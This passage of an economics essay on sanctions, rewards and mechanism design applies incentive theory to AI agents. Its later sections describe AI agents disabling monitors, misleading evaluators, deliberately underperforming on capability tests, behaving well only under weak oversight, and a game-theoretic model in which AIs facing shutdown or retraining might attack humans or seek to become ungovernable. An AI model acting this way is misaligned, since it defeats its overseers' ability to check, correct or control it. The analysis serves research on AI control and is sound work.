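Mistakes can also trigger promised payments. If a fault sends agent 2 to the fast server in 1% of rounds, the outsider owes agent 1 a payment of 10 each time, or 0.1 per round on average. Monderer and Tennenholtz warn that system failures could force the outsider to honour offers it never expected to pay, and that players could collude to collect them. In their example, two agents who agree to share the fast server get 16 between them, compared with 10 when they use different servers. Promises of 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2, instead of 10 to each, would have been enough. The agents would then get only 7 between them from sharing the fast server and 8 from sharing the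 slow one. This is a reason to keep promises small even if they are meant to cost nothing.

Under a sanction scheme, the players pay for the sanctioner's mistakes. If the sanctioner fines a fishing crew that kept to its quota, the crew bears the loss and the sanctioner may profit. The sanctioner therefore has less reason to avoid mistakes than an outsider who pays for their own.

The most important omission is probably that sanctions require the power to take something away. Anyone with money and a good reputation can offer rewards, but a sanctioner needs some hold over the players, such as a deposit, a licence it can revoke or the backing of a court. The players must also be unable or unwilling to leave. In the running example, a player who complies gets 3 under sanctions and 5 under rewards, so a player who could get 4 elsewhere would stay only for the rewards.

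### Finding the cheapest promises

The price of a single target profile is easy to calculate, because the designer only has to consider each player's alternatives while the others comply. But accepting any of several outcomes can be much cheaper. Eidenbenz and colleagues give an example with four acceptable outcomes, where bringing about a particular one would cost 11, but a designer who accepts any of the four pays at most 2.

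Finding the cheapest promises for a set of outcomes is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *K-Implementation* contained a proof of this result and a fast algorithm for an "exact" version of the problem, in which every acceptable action has to stay undominated, but Eidenbenz and colleagues found errors in both. The proof translated logical formulas into games where a budget of 2 was supposed to suffice only if the formula could be true, but 2 also suffices for some formulas that cannot be true. The algorithm sometimes overpays, and in one game it spends 5 when 3 would be enough.

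*Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation* (Deng, Tang and Zheng, 2016) gives a correct proof that the problem is hard for games with six players. It also proves this for two players, but only if a random mixture of actions may count as dominating an action. *Game Implementation* (Chen, Haydn and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is hard for two players without such mixtures, even when the only question is whether the outsider can succeed with promises that cost nothing. It also proves that the exact version is hard for two players.

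Chen and colleagues trace the difficulty to the designer having to pick, for each unwanted action, an acceptable action to dominate it. If a player has ten unwanted actions and five acceptable ones, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, ways to do this. The choices also interact, because a promise costs nothing only if it applies to a combination of actions that the players will not choose. In a small example from the paper, moving a promise of 0.1 from the outcome the players reach to one they do not reach cuts the cost from 1.1 to 1.

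Sanctions largely avoid this problem. Deng and colleagues point out in a footnote that a solution always exists if payments can be infinitely negative. A designer who can impose sanctions of any size doesn't need to search for a solution, because they can attach a huge sanction to every unwanted action. The search is otherwise hard because the designer is trying to save money.

### Rewards in games played over time

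The games discussed so far are played once. In *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2024) consider systems that run for ever, moving from state to state as the agents act. Each agent collects a payoff in every state and wants the highest long-run average. A principal wants the system to satisfy a goal written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this happens again and again". It has a budget of extra rewards, which it can attach to particular agents in particular states. Gutierrez and colleagues call the principal's problem "equilibrium design".

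For example, two robots shuttle between opposite corners of a small grid. Each move lowers a robot's payoff by 1 and each arrival raises it by 3. The shortest trip takes two moves and goes through either of two middle squares, so a robot averages 0.5 per move on either route. In some equilibria the robots keep meeting in the same middle square and may collide. The principal can add 1 to one robot's payoff whenever it arrives through the first middle square, and 1 to the other's whenever it arrives through the second. Each robot then averages 1 per move on its rewarded route, and the robots use different squares in every equilibrium.

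Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish weak implementation, in which at least one equilibrium meets the goal, from strong implementation, in which an equilibrium exists and all equilibria meet the goal. The rewards for the robots achieve strong implementation. The difficulty of deciding whether a given budget is enough depends on the type of implementation and on the language used to state the goal. The goal can be stated in linear temporal logic (LTL) or in GR(1), a less expressive fragment of LTL for goals of the form "if these conditions keep recurring, so do those".

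| Goal written in | Some equilibrium meets the goal | Every equilibrium meets the goal |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In an NP problem, a proposed solution comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. Σ₂ᴾ is one level above NP, because even after somebody proposes a reward scheme, the principal still has to rule out every bad equilibrium. Trying all the schemes is rarely practical, since there are about 30 million with just two agents, ten states and a budget of 10. These are worst-case results, and particular systems may be much easier.

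The budget here is not comparable with the price in *K-Implementation*, because it counts every reward attached to a state once, whether the agents never visit that state or visit it repeatedly. By this measure, the two promises in the server example would cost 20 instead of nothing, while the robots' rewards add little to the budget even though the robots collect them forever. The rewards also depend only on the current state, not on what happened before, so the method cannot always secure goals such as "this never happens". A scheme that treats a second offence more severely than the first, like the governance graph of Pierucci and colleagues, needs a record of the past.

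### Sanctions that are not money

A designer who controls a service can also make it worse for those who misuse it. *Intervention Mechanism Design for Networks With Selfish Users* (Park and van der Schaar, 2010) analyses this approach for communication networks. The network manager commits to a rule, which users learn before choosing how to use the network. The manager then observes a signal of what they did and responds as the rule specifies. In one application, users share a channel and each is tempted to transmit too often. The manager can jam their packets, which is a sanction that involves no payment.

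As with a fine, the threat of jamming may be enough, and if users comply, the manager can leave the network alone. A manager who has to act before the users do can influence them only by using up some of the network's capacity. Park and van der Schaar also see advantages in jamming over charging users. Collecting payments can be costly on a network that anyone can join, whereas users cannot avoid jamming while they are on the network.

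The manager may also need to know less about users to destroy packets than to set a fine. If a user raises its data rate by 10% by transmitting too often, and the manager responds by destroying a fifth of its packets, the user ends up with 12% less data than if it had complied. Any user who wants more data is worse off, whether it values a megabyte at a cent or a dollar. To set a fine, the manager would have to know how much the user values data.

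The approach shares some weaknesses with fines. A rule may allow several equilibria, and Park and van der Schaar assume that users will play the one the manager prefers. If the signal is unreliable, the manager may also jam users who complied. This wastes the jammed packets, whereas a mistaken fine only transfers money.

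## Does compliance follow whatever the agents want?

The thresholds of 2 and 4 in the running example come from a payoff table. A designer has no such table for unfamiliar agents, and AI agents are a hard case because training can give them goals that even their developers don't know about. Pierucci and colleagues think sanctions avoid this problem. They write that under a well-designed institution, aligned behaviour becomes each agent's best response "regardless of internal preferences", and that agents may keep "arbitrary internal goals", including a preference for deception.

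A weaker version of this claim is true. A city can use fines to deter people from parking in front of fire hydrants without knowing why they park there. One driver may be late for a film and another may be delivering flowers, but a fine of 100 deters both if neither would pay 100 for the space. The city does need to know roughly how much people would pay, because the fine will not deter a driver who would pay 200.

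The full claim assumes that the agent's goal and the sanction can be measured in the same unit, so that one can be subtracted from the other, and that there is a limit to what an agent can gain by violating the rule. It also assumes that the agent knows the rule, responds to consequences, and cannot interfere with the sanctioning process.

### Goals and fines on one scale

The fishing crews want money and pay fines in money, so the subtraction is straightforward. Other agents may want something quite different, and the numbers in a payoff table have no natural unit. Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by ten changes none of its choices in the base game. To say that a sanction of 5 exceeds a gain of 2, the designer has to know how much the agent minds the sanction. Let w stand for the payoff that the agent loses per unit of sanction:

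modified payoff = payoff from the agent's own goal − w × sanction

An agent violates when g, its largest deviation gain on its own scale, is greater than w × S. An agent that minds the sanction therefore violates when S is less than g/w, which is the deviation gain in units of the sanction. If the sanction is a fine, g/w is the most the agent would pay for the chance to violate.

Some agents have no such ratio. An agent with no use for money has a w of zero when the sanction is a fine. Others may refuse to make the trade at all, like a person who will break a certain law whatever the sanction because they believe obeying it would be a sin.

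The best reply is that almost any goal takes resources. Pierucci and colleagues describe instrumental convergence, the theory that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Even an agent that only wanted to calculate digits of π could use more computers. They present this as a danger, but it is also a reason to expect that agents with all sorts of goals would care about losing money, computing time or permissions.

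This is fairly convincing for agents with long-term goals, but less so for an agent whose goal is to publish one document today, since that agent has little use for money tomorrow. The theory also suggests only that w is positive, not how large it is.

A designer can sometimes avoid the conversion by taking away what the violation provides. For example, Park and van der Schaar's network manager destroys the packets of users who transmit too often. But this works only on users who want more data. A user who floods the channel to block a rival might not mind losing packets.

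### Why the gain needs a limit

Once the gains are in units of the sanction, the correct version of the claim is easy to prove.

The bounded-gain result applies when every agent minds the sanction (w > 0) and no agent gains more than B from deviating, measured in units of the sanction. Any sanction above B then makes every agent strictly better off complying than violating.

An agent that violates gains at most g from its goal and loses w × S to the sanction. Since g is at most w × B and S is greater than B, the loss is larger than the gain. The proof does not depend on the goal. As before, B has to cover the gains in every case to make compliance dominant, but only the gains when everyone else complies to make it a Nash equilibrium.

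If agents can have any preferences at all, then for any finite sanction, some possible agent will violate. A fishing crew that gains 2 by violating and faces a sanction of 5, with w equal to 1, complies. A crew that cares three times as much about its goal, but minds the sanction no more, gains 6 and violates. If the designer raises the sanction to 50, a crew that cares 26 times as much gains 52 and still violates. In general, an agent that cares k times as much gains k × g, which exceeds w × S when k is large enough. An agent with a w of zero violates for any gain, however small. If w is negative, as it might be for a protester who wants to be arrested, a larger sanction makes violating more attractive.

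A large enough sanction can deter any given agent that minds the sanction and has a finite gain from deviating, but no single sanction deters every possible agent. Pierucci and colleagues prove something like the first claim, though their phrase "regardless of internal preferences" suggests that one sanction could work for all agents. The sanction has to exceed the agent's gain, which depends on its preferences, so even a designer who doesn't know an agent's goal needs to know how strong that goal is relative to the sanction.

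Pierucci and colleagues say this matters more for AI agents than for people. Moral commitments, emotions and concern for reputation help make people comply, so a fine of 3 might deter someone who would gain 5 by breaking a rule if guilt makes up the difference (although fines can also weaken such motives). Pierucci and colleagues think AI systems may lack reliable equivalents, so they propose relying on formal sanctions alone, which then have to exceed the whole gain.

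It is often reasonable to assume a limit, and the designer may be able to create one. An AI purchasing agent that can spend at most 500 per order cannot divert more than 500 at a time. If it could use its own money for the same purpose, it would have little reason to risk a fine of several thousand. The assumption is least safe when a single violation could put the agent beyond anyone's control, because the gain then includes everything the agent could do afterwards.

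### Agents that do not respond to consequences

A sanction affects an agent's choice only if the agent expects it. Publishing the rules, as Pierucci and colleagues propose, helps when agents don't know the rules, but not when they know them and disregard the penalty. In one experiment, a simulated agent did not treat sanctions as a loss.

It is also debatable whether AI systems have preferences in the required sense. The economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) reply in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that "preferences" can be shorthand for coherent behaviour. If a system makes stable and consistent choices, an observer can describe it as maximising a payoff, whatever happens inside it. They cite studies in which GPT models often passed standard consistency tests and larger models' choices fitted a payoff function better. This is some evidence that AI systems would respond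 to incentives in a regular way, but it does not show how much weight they would give a particular sanction. Bergemann and colleagues also acknowledge that measured preferences can depend on the prompt.

Systems might also come to comply without reasoning about sanctions. If developers retrain or remove every system they catch breaking the rules, the systems that remain will tend to be those they have not caught. Bergemann and colleagues point out that this favours systems that misbehave only when oversight is weak, as well as systems that comply.

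### Agents that can interfere with the sanctioner

In the modified payoff, the sanction is a fixed consequence of the violation. Suppose instead that a player in the running example can disable the monitor, which reduces their own payoff by c. If the other player complies, violating and disabling the monitor gives 5 − c, while complying gives 3. The player therefore gains by interfering if c is less than 2, the deviation gain. The sanction does not appear in this comparison, so raising it from 5 to 5,000 would make no difference.

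This is awkward for Pierucci and colleagues because the agents they worry about are the ones most likely to interfere. In some of the experiments that motivate their proposal, AI models misled their evaluators or tried to disable oversight.

The designer can treat interference as another violation, with its own sanction. This works if a second monitor, which the agent cannot reach, detects the interference. Pierucci and colleagues also keep the institution outside the agents' code and record events in logs that allow additions but no changes. Such measures raise c, and they are sufficient if c then exceeds the deviation gain, so the designer again needs a rough estimate of that gain.

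### Making violations impossible

If an agent might not respond to any sanction, the designer can switch from enforcement to regimentation, which means trying to remove the forbidden action. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), a study of norm-governed software agents, formally describes this as making some of a system's possible paths inaccessible.

Bergemann and colleagues model prohibition as the limiting case of a sanction, a reward of −∞. For an agent that maximises the sum of its own payoff and the reward, this has the same effect as making the action unavailable. In practice the two can differ greatly, because a locked door would stop an agent that does not mind fines, while even an infinite fine would not. Regimentation therefore comes closest to working regardless of what the agent wants.

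*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that regimentation leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as a driver who has to speed in an emergency. Regimentation also works better for preventing actions than for making agents take them. A harbour authority could chain up a boat to stop a crew from fishing, but it has no comparable way to make the crew report its catch honestly.

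Many systems use both methods. In an example from *Governing Governance*, a passenger who boards a train without a ticket must pay a fine, and the guard throws them off if they refuse. The fine works only on passengers who mind it or who want to stay on the train, but the guard can remove anyone. The governance graph of Pierucci and colleagues can work similarly, because each standing can restrict what an agent is able to do. Suspending an agent that ignores warnings and fines can prevent it from repeating its violations, though not from committing the first ones.

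### When only the agent knows the circumstances

A fine can handle the emergency driver better than a speed limiter. Suppose speeding is worth 3 to a driver on an ordinary trip and 5 in an emergency, and the authority cannot tell the two apart. With a fine of 4, the driver speeds only in emergencies, which is what the authority wants. But no fine achieves this with a thrill-seeker for whom speeding is worth 5 on an ordinary trip and 3 in an emergency. A fine above 5 stops all speeding, a fine below 3 stops none, and a fine in between stops it only in emergencies.

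Bergemann and colleagues derive a general condition of this kind. In their model, the designer knows neither the agent's preferences nor its abilities. The agent first reports its type, meaning its preferences, abilities and information. It then acts and receives its own payoff plus a reward that the designer has tied to the report and the action. The reward can be negative, which makes it a sanction.

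The first case is an agent whose type the designer knows, but which can see circumstances that the designer cannot. The designer wants a particular action in each circumstance. A reward that depends only on the action can achieve this exactly when the agent could not increase its total payoff by rearranging those actions among the circumstances. The first driver would gain 3 by speeding on the ordinary trip and lose 5 by driving slowly in the emergency, a net loss of 2, so a suitable fine exists. The thrill-seeker would gain 5 and lose 3, a net gain of 2, so no fine would work.

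If the agent's type is also unknown, the designer has to prevent it from posing as another type, and a similar test applies to the reports. If the designer knows the agent's type and the agent has no private information about its circumstances, suitable rewards can produce any behaviour the agent is capable of, however strange its goals. But when the right action depends on something only the agent can see, a limit on the agent's gain may not be enough. The thrill-seeker's gains never exceed 5, yet the authority cannot get what it wants even with unlimited fines.

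### Abilities that agents can hide but not fake

Bergemann and colleagues assume that an AI agent can pretend to be less capable than it is, by failing tests on purpose, but not more capable, because it would have to pass tests that are beyond it. This assumption reduces the number of lies the designer has to prevent.

They illustrate this with an AI that always prefers to do too much by a fixed amount, its bias. The designer can respond with a cap, such as a spending limit. Suppose the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the bias is 0.25. The best cap is then 0.75, which reduces the average squared error from about 0.063 to 0.042. The best cap is lower when the bias is larger.

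If more capable AIs are less biased, the designer can give higher caps to AIs with higher test scores. An AI that underperformed would only get a lower cap, so the designer does as well as if it knew every AI's ability and bias. If more capable AIs are more biased, the designer would like to give them lower caps, but they would then underperform to get higher ones. Testing doesn't help in this case, and the best the designer can do is set the same cap for every AI.

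### Scoring agents against one another

With two or more agents, the designer can use their beliefs about one another. Bergemann and colleagues assume that agents of different types have different beliefs about the other agents' types. The designer knows which beliefs each type holds, and scores each agent on how well the beliefs of its reported type predicted the other agents' reports. An agent that lies about its type can expect a lower score.

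The designer multiplies this score by a large factor to make honesty worthwhile, cancels whatever the reported type would have gained or lost from the required action, and prohibits all other actions. If the factor is large enough, it is an equilibrium for every agent to be honest and obedient, and the designer can obtain any behaviour the agents are capable of.

The closer the two types' beliefs are, the larger the factor has to be. In an example from the paper, one type of agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent is of type H, and the second type is certain of it. Honesty raises the expected score by 2/9 for both types, so if lying could gain an agent up to 10 in other ways, a factor of 45 would be enough to offset this. If the two types' beliefs differed by only one percentage point, the factor would have to be 50,000.

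Bergemann and colleagues are not worried by such numbers because they assume that rewards for AI agents are "free" and "unbounded". This is plausible if the reward is a number in a training program, which a developer can increase at no cost, but much less plausible if the sanction is a fine taken from a deposit.

Even with free and unbounded rewards, the proof needs a limit on the gain from lying, which exists because the designer considers only a finite number of possible types. A designer who allowed for every possible preference would have no such limit and so could not choose a factor, just as it could not choose a sanction in the bounded-gain result. There may also be other equilibria, and Bergemann and colleagues leave preventing collusion to future work.

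Another of their results has the same form. A weak AI monitors a stronger one, whose bias it can observe, and chooses the stronger AI's rewards from a menu. The monitor is also biased, so it might choose rewards that steer the stronger AI towards what the monitor prefers. To prevent this, each option on the menu also rewards two extreme actions. If the monitor chooses an option that does not match the stronger AI's bias, the stronger AI will sometimes take an extreme action, and the monitor loses more from this than it gains from steering.

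The designer only needs to know a limit on the size of the monitor's bias, not the bias itself. If the right action is always between 0 and 1 and the monitor's bias is at most 0.1, an upper extreme just above 1.56 is far enough away. If the bias could be as large as 1, the extreme has to be above 3.73. Without such a limit, no extreme would be far enough away for every monitor.

A designer could be wrong about the limit. In a commentary on the paper, the blog Knowledge Problem objects that the designer's beliefs are fixed from the start and that the model does not specify who may change the rules when circumstances change. It compares this with electricity markets in which household devices bid for power every few minutes. When demand is too high, the price rises until demand falls, without anyone telling the operator how much they value hot water. Somebody also has the authority to revise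 the market's rules. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households, those on this kind of contract cut their peak demand by 15 to 17%. A designer of sanctions could likewise start with a rough estimate and correct it, provided the early violations were not disastrous.

### An agent with nothing to lose

A sanction can take away only what the agent would have kept by complying, so the threat of punishment gives no incentive to an agent that expects to lose everything even if it complies.

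Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that advanced AI systems with goals of their own will be in this position under current law. The law treats AI systems as property, so a company can switch them off or retrain them at will. The company also has a commercial reason to do so, because a system whose goals overlap with its own by 80% is worth much more to it than one whose goals overlap by 40%. Either action would prevent the AI from achieving its goal, and the AI can expect one or the other even if it breaks no rules.

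They model a game between humans and AIs in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the running example, and a sanction of more than 2,000 would in theory make ignoring dominant for the AI. But nobody could impose it, because an AI that attacked and won could not be punished, and one that lost would be destroyed anyway.

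Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then trade with people, for example medical research for computing time, and would have wealth and future business to lose. Courts could set penalties in proportion to the violation. They do not think a promise not to shut AIs down would be enough on its own, because people could not credibly commit to keeping it as AIs became more capable. Trade gives both sides a continuing reason to cooperate. Even so, mutual attack remains an equilibrium alongside cooperation, as joint violation does in the running example when the sanction is between 2 and 4.

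Ordinary damages reflect the harm done, but an AI that secretly improved its own abilities might do no immediate harm. Salib and Goldstein would instead base the penalty on how useful the violation was to an AI trying to become ungovernable, which makes it a deterrent sanction rather than a Pigouvian tax. They warn that penalties could also be too harsh, because an AI that could not trade without incurring them would have little reason to cooperate.

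The argument that AIs have nothing to lose assumes that they expect the same fate however they behave. If a company kept well-behaved systems running, the threat of shutdown could deter even an AI with no legal rights. For example, if compliance gave an AI a 60% chance of continuing to operate and a violation gave it none, then by committing a violation it would lose, in expectation, 60% of the value it placed on continuing. A company could promise this, but it would have a commercial reason to break the promise whenever a better system became available. Another option, which Salib and Goldstein mention in a footnote, is to train AIs to want to obey the law. Compliance would then depend less on penalties, but the designer would again have to shape what the agent wants.

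Salib and Goldstein accept that incentives would not restrain an arbitrarily powerful AI. In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the resources from fighting, so an AI would prefer any peaceful arrangement that left it with more. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%, it would need more than 93%. Trade makes peace more attractive, and Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI that was better than people at everything could benefit from leaving some tasks to people. But an AI with unlimited time, energy and computing power would have no use for trade, and if it were also certain to win without losses, it would have no reason to accept an arrangement that left people with anything.

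## How can a designer set sanctions without knowing the agents' payoffs?

The bounded-gain result showed that a designer can enforce a target profile knowing only a limit on what agents could gain by violating. Choosing the target takes more knowledge, because the social optimum depends on everyone's payoffs. Suppose a lone violator in the running example gets 10 instead of 5. The other player still gets −3, so the total is 7, compared with 6 when both comply. A sanction that made both players comply would lower the total by 1, and the designer might never notice, because the sanction would work as planned.

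### Charging for harm or forbidding it

Suppose that each time someone performs an act, it does 3 units of harm to other people. Four people are considering it, and it is worth 1, 2, 4 and 6 to them, but the authority does not know these values. If the authority does nothing, all four go ahead, which produces benefits of 13 and harm of 12, for a total of 1. If it charges 3 for the act, only the people who value it at 4 and 6 go ahead. The benefits are then 10 and the harm is 6, so the total is 4, the best possible result. (The charge only moves money around, so it does not affect the total.) If the authority instead imposes a sanction of 10, nobody acts and the total is 0, which is worse than having no rule. This is over-deterrence, in which a sanction prevents acts that are worth more than the harm they do.

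The charge of 3 is a Pigouvian tax, which the authority can set only if it knows the harm. To set the sanction of 10, it only has to know that nobody values the act at 10 or more. The table shows the total for everyone if the harm is 3 and if it is actually 7.

| | Harm is 3 | Harm is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | −15 |
| Charge of 3 | 4 | −4 |
| Charge of 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Sanction of 10 | 0 | 0 |

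If the harm is 7, nobody should act, and a charge of 3 is too low. But an authority that thinks harms of 3 and 7 are equally likely does best to charge the average, 5. This gives an average total of 1, compared with 0 for either the charge of 3 or the sanction. Uncertainty about the harm is therefore not enough to justify forbidding an act. The case for forbidding it is strongest when the authority is confident that the harm exceeds any possible benefit but cannot say by how much. The sanction then stops everyone, as a correct charge would, but doesn't require a precise estimate of the harm.

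The law professor Robert Cooter worked out this distinction in "Prices and Sanctions" (1984). *The Carrot and the Stick*, the magazine *Regulation*'s 1985 digest of the article, defines a price as money paid for doing something the law permits and a sanction as a penalty for doing something it forbids. A price makes the cost rise gradually as someone does more of the activity, while a sanction usually makes it jump as soon as someone breaks the law.

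People respond differently to a charge per unit than to a fine for exceeding a limit. Suppose a fishing crew gains 4x − x² by landing x tonnes above its quota. If the authority charges 1 per extra tonne, the crew lands 1.5 extra tonnes, and raising the charge to 1.2 cuts this to 1.4. If the authority instead allows 1.5 extra tonnes for free and fines the crew 3 for landing any more, the crew could gain at most 0.25 by exceeding the limit, so it lands 1.5. It would do the same if the fine were 2 or 4, but if the authority lowered the limit to 1.2, the crew would land 1.2. With a sanction, a mistake in setting the limit therefore matters much more than a mistake in setting the fine.

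Cooter advised using sanctions when officials can find out the right level of an activity more easily than the harm it does, and prices when the harm is easier to find out. Accident law uses both. Under strict liability, injurers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, which works like a price. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less than the required care, which works like a sanction.

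Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, discusses two reasons to forbid an act rather than let people do it and pay for the damage. First, a ban on theft forces anyone who wants somebody's golf clubs to buy them, and a sale establishes what the clubs are worth to the owner more cheaply than a court could. Second, some harms have no price. A parent may feel that no sum of money could make up for the death of a child. Damages can still deter such harms if they exceed the injurer's gain.

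Cooter shows how a court could calculate such damages if the community already has a standard of care. Suppose the standard requires a company to spend $100 on a precaution that lowers the probability of a fatal accident by 0.0001. A company that skips the precaution saves $100, so the damages should be $100/0.0001, or $1 million. The court needs to know what the precaution costs and how much it reduces the risk, but it does not have to value the child's life. The method leaves that problem to whoever sets the standard, who must decide whether the precaution is worth $100.

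### Asking the agents

A designer who doesn't know the agents' payoffs can try asking the agents for them. Suppose an authority is deciding whether to close a fishing ground for a season so that the stock can recover. Compared with leaving it open, closure is worth 5 to crew A, 2 to crew B and −4 to crew C. The total is 3, so the authority should close the ground. But if it just adds up what the crews report, crew C can keep the ground open by claiming that closure is worth −100 to it.

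The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, removes the incentive to lie by making each agent pay for the loss its report causes the others. In the version that Clarke proposed, it works like this:

1. Each crew reports what closure is worth to it.
2. The authority closes the ground if the reports add up to more than zero.
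3. For each crew, the authority works out what it would have decided without that crew's report. If the decision would have been different, the crew pays what the others lose by the change.

If the crews report honestly, the ground closes. Without crew A's report, the total would be −2 and the ground would stay open. Closure leaves the other two crews worse off by 2 in total, so crew A pays 2. Removing only crew B's report, or only crew C's, would not change the decision, so those crews pay nothing.

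Crew C could keep the ground open by claiming to lose more than 7. The other crews would then miss out on benefits of 7, so crew C would pay 7 to avoid a loss of 4. Crew A cannot reduce its payment, because any report above 2 closes the ground and leaves the payment at 2. If closure were worth only 1 to crew A, it could still get the ground closed by exaggerating, but it would pay 2 for something worth 1.

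The general argument is short. Let vᵢ(d) be the true value of decision d to agent i, and Rᵢ(d) the total value of d in the other agents' reports. Let Mᵢ be the highest total that those reports would give if the designer ignored agent i. Agent i pays Mᵢ − Rᵢ(d), so it ends up with

vᵢ(d) + Rᵢ(d) − Mᵢ.

Agent i cannot affect Mᵢ, so it wants d to maximise vᵢ(d) + Rᵢ(d). The designer chooses d to maximise agent i's report plus Rᵢ(d), which is the same quantity if agent i reports vᵢ truthfully. This is true even if the other agents lie, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

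Each payment is a Pigouvian tax on the harm an agent causes the others, as measured by their reports. The mechanism only gives the authority a basis for deciding what to enforce. Sanctions are needed too, because crew C may still want to fish in the closed ground at night.

### Budgets that do not balance

In the example, the authority ends up with 2, and it cannot simply give this back to the crews. Suppose it split each crew's payment equally between the other two. Crew C would receive 1 if it were honest, but 2.5 if it claimed to lose 6, because the ground would still close while crew A's payment would rise to 4 and crew B would have to pay 1. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that if honesty is dominant and the designer always makes the best decision, the payments cannot balance for every possible set of valuations. A surplus has to go to somebody outside the group.

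VCG can also run a deficit. Suppose that a tenant would pay up to 10 for insulation that would cost the landlord 7 to install. Under VCG, the tenant pays the landlord's reported cost, 7, and the landlord receives the tenant's reported value, 10. Neither can gain by lying, but somebody else has to provide the missing 3.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism for trade between two parties with private information can be efficient, balance its budget and leave both parties willing to take part. Ghoroghi explains this result in connection with building retrofits. It holds even if honesty only has to be each party's best reply to the other's honesty, given what each believes about the other. The theorem assumes that the parties are unsure whether the trade is worthwhile. If everyone knew that the insulation would never cost more than 7 and that the tenant would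 always be willing to pay at least 8, a fixed price of 7.5 would meet all three conditions.

The designer has to give up some requirement, and voluntary participation is the obvious one for a designer who can impose sanctions. If the parties cannot refuse to take part, some mechanisms are efficient, balance the budget, and make honesty a best reply for each party when the others are honest. Some parties may then expect to lose by taking part. For example, a landlord with unusually high costs might have to contribute to a scheme from which it gets nothing.

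### When the agents know each other's payoffs

Neighbouring firms or fishing crews may know a lot about each other's business that the authority does not. The designer can then aim for a mechanism with the right Nash equilibria, rather than one that gives everyone a dominant strategy. Laffont and Maskin (1982) observe in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation* that results have been more encouraging for this weaker goal.

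A mechanism implements a rule if, in every state of the world, its Nash equilibria lead to exactly the outcomes that the rule prescribes. Maskin found that only monotonic rules can be implemented. A rule is monotonic if it still prescribes an outcome after any change of state that doesn't lower that outcome relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking.

The energy authority's original rule passes this test. Oil is optimal in state 1 but not in state 2, and Alice ranks oil above coal and nuclear power in state 1 but below them in state 2. Maskin then changes the example so that the rule fails:

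| | Alice | Bob | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| State 2 | gas, oil, nuclear, coal | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | nuclear |

The only change between the states is that Alice comes to prefer nuclear power to coal. If a mechanism worked, it would have an equilibrium in state 1 that leads to oil. Bob's ranking is the same in state 2, so he would still have no reason to depart from that equilibrium. Alice would depart only to get gas, the one fuel she prefers to oil in both states. But if she could get gas by changing her action, she would already have done so in state 1, and there would have been no equilibrium there to begin with. Oil is therefore an equilibrium outcome in state 2 as well, although the authority wants nuclear power.

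Monotonicity is a problem for a designer who wants the highest total payoff, because that total depends on how strongly people prefer each outcome, not just on how they rank them. Suppose oil is worth 3 to Alice and 5 to Bob, while gas is worth 4 to Alice and 2 to Bob. Oil has the higher total, 8 against 6. If gas were worth 10 to Alice, its total would be 12 and the authority should choose gas. But Alice and Bob would still rank the two fuels as before, so no mechanism that only picks a fuel could distinguish the two cases. Payments can reveal the difference, because Alice would pay 5 to have gas instead of oil only in the second case. In that case, oil without a payment falls in her ranking relative to gas with a payment of 5.

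*Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999) proves that with three or more people, monotonicity is sufficient if the rule also satisfies "no veto power". This condition requires that an outcome counts as optimal whenever everyone, or everyone but one person, ranks it first.

### Two firms that set each other's prices

A regulator who can use payments has a simpler option, the compensation mechanism of Varian (1994), in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed*. Suppose that firm 1 earns 10x − x²/2 by producing x units, and that its production costs firm 2 x²/2. Left alone, firm 1 produces 10 units, earns 50 and costs firm 2 the same amount. The total profit, 10x − x², is highest at 5 units. Both firms know these figures, but the regulator does not. The mechanism has three steps:

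1. The firms simultaneously name prices per unit of production. Firm 1's price, p₁, is the compensation that firm 2 will receive. Firm 2's price, p₂, is the tax that firm 1 will pay.
2. Firm 1 sees the tax and chooses how much to produce.
3. The regulator collects p₂x from firm 1, pays p₁x to firm 2, and fines firm 1 (p₁ − p₂)² if the prices differ.

In the second step, firm 1 does best by producing 10 − p₂ units. Its own price affects only the fine, so in the first step it tries to match the price it expects from firm 2. Firm 2 cannot change its compensation per unit, but it can use the tax to change how much firm 1 produces.

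If both prices were 6, firm 1 would produce 4 units. A small increase in output would cost firm 2 about 4 per unit and bring in 6 in compensation, so firm 2 would lower the tax. If both prices were 4, firm 1 would produce 6 units, the last of which would cost firm 2 more than it brought in, so firm 2 would raise the tax. Prices of 5 are the only ones that neither firm wants to change. Firm 1 then produces 5 units, as the regulator wanted, and its tax of 25 exactly covers firm 2's compensation. Each firm is left with 12.5.

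The result depends on subgame perfection, which requires firm 1's production to be its best choice after any tax, including taxes that firm 2 does not end up naming. Without this requirement, almost any pair of matching prices could be a Nash equilibrium.

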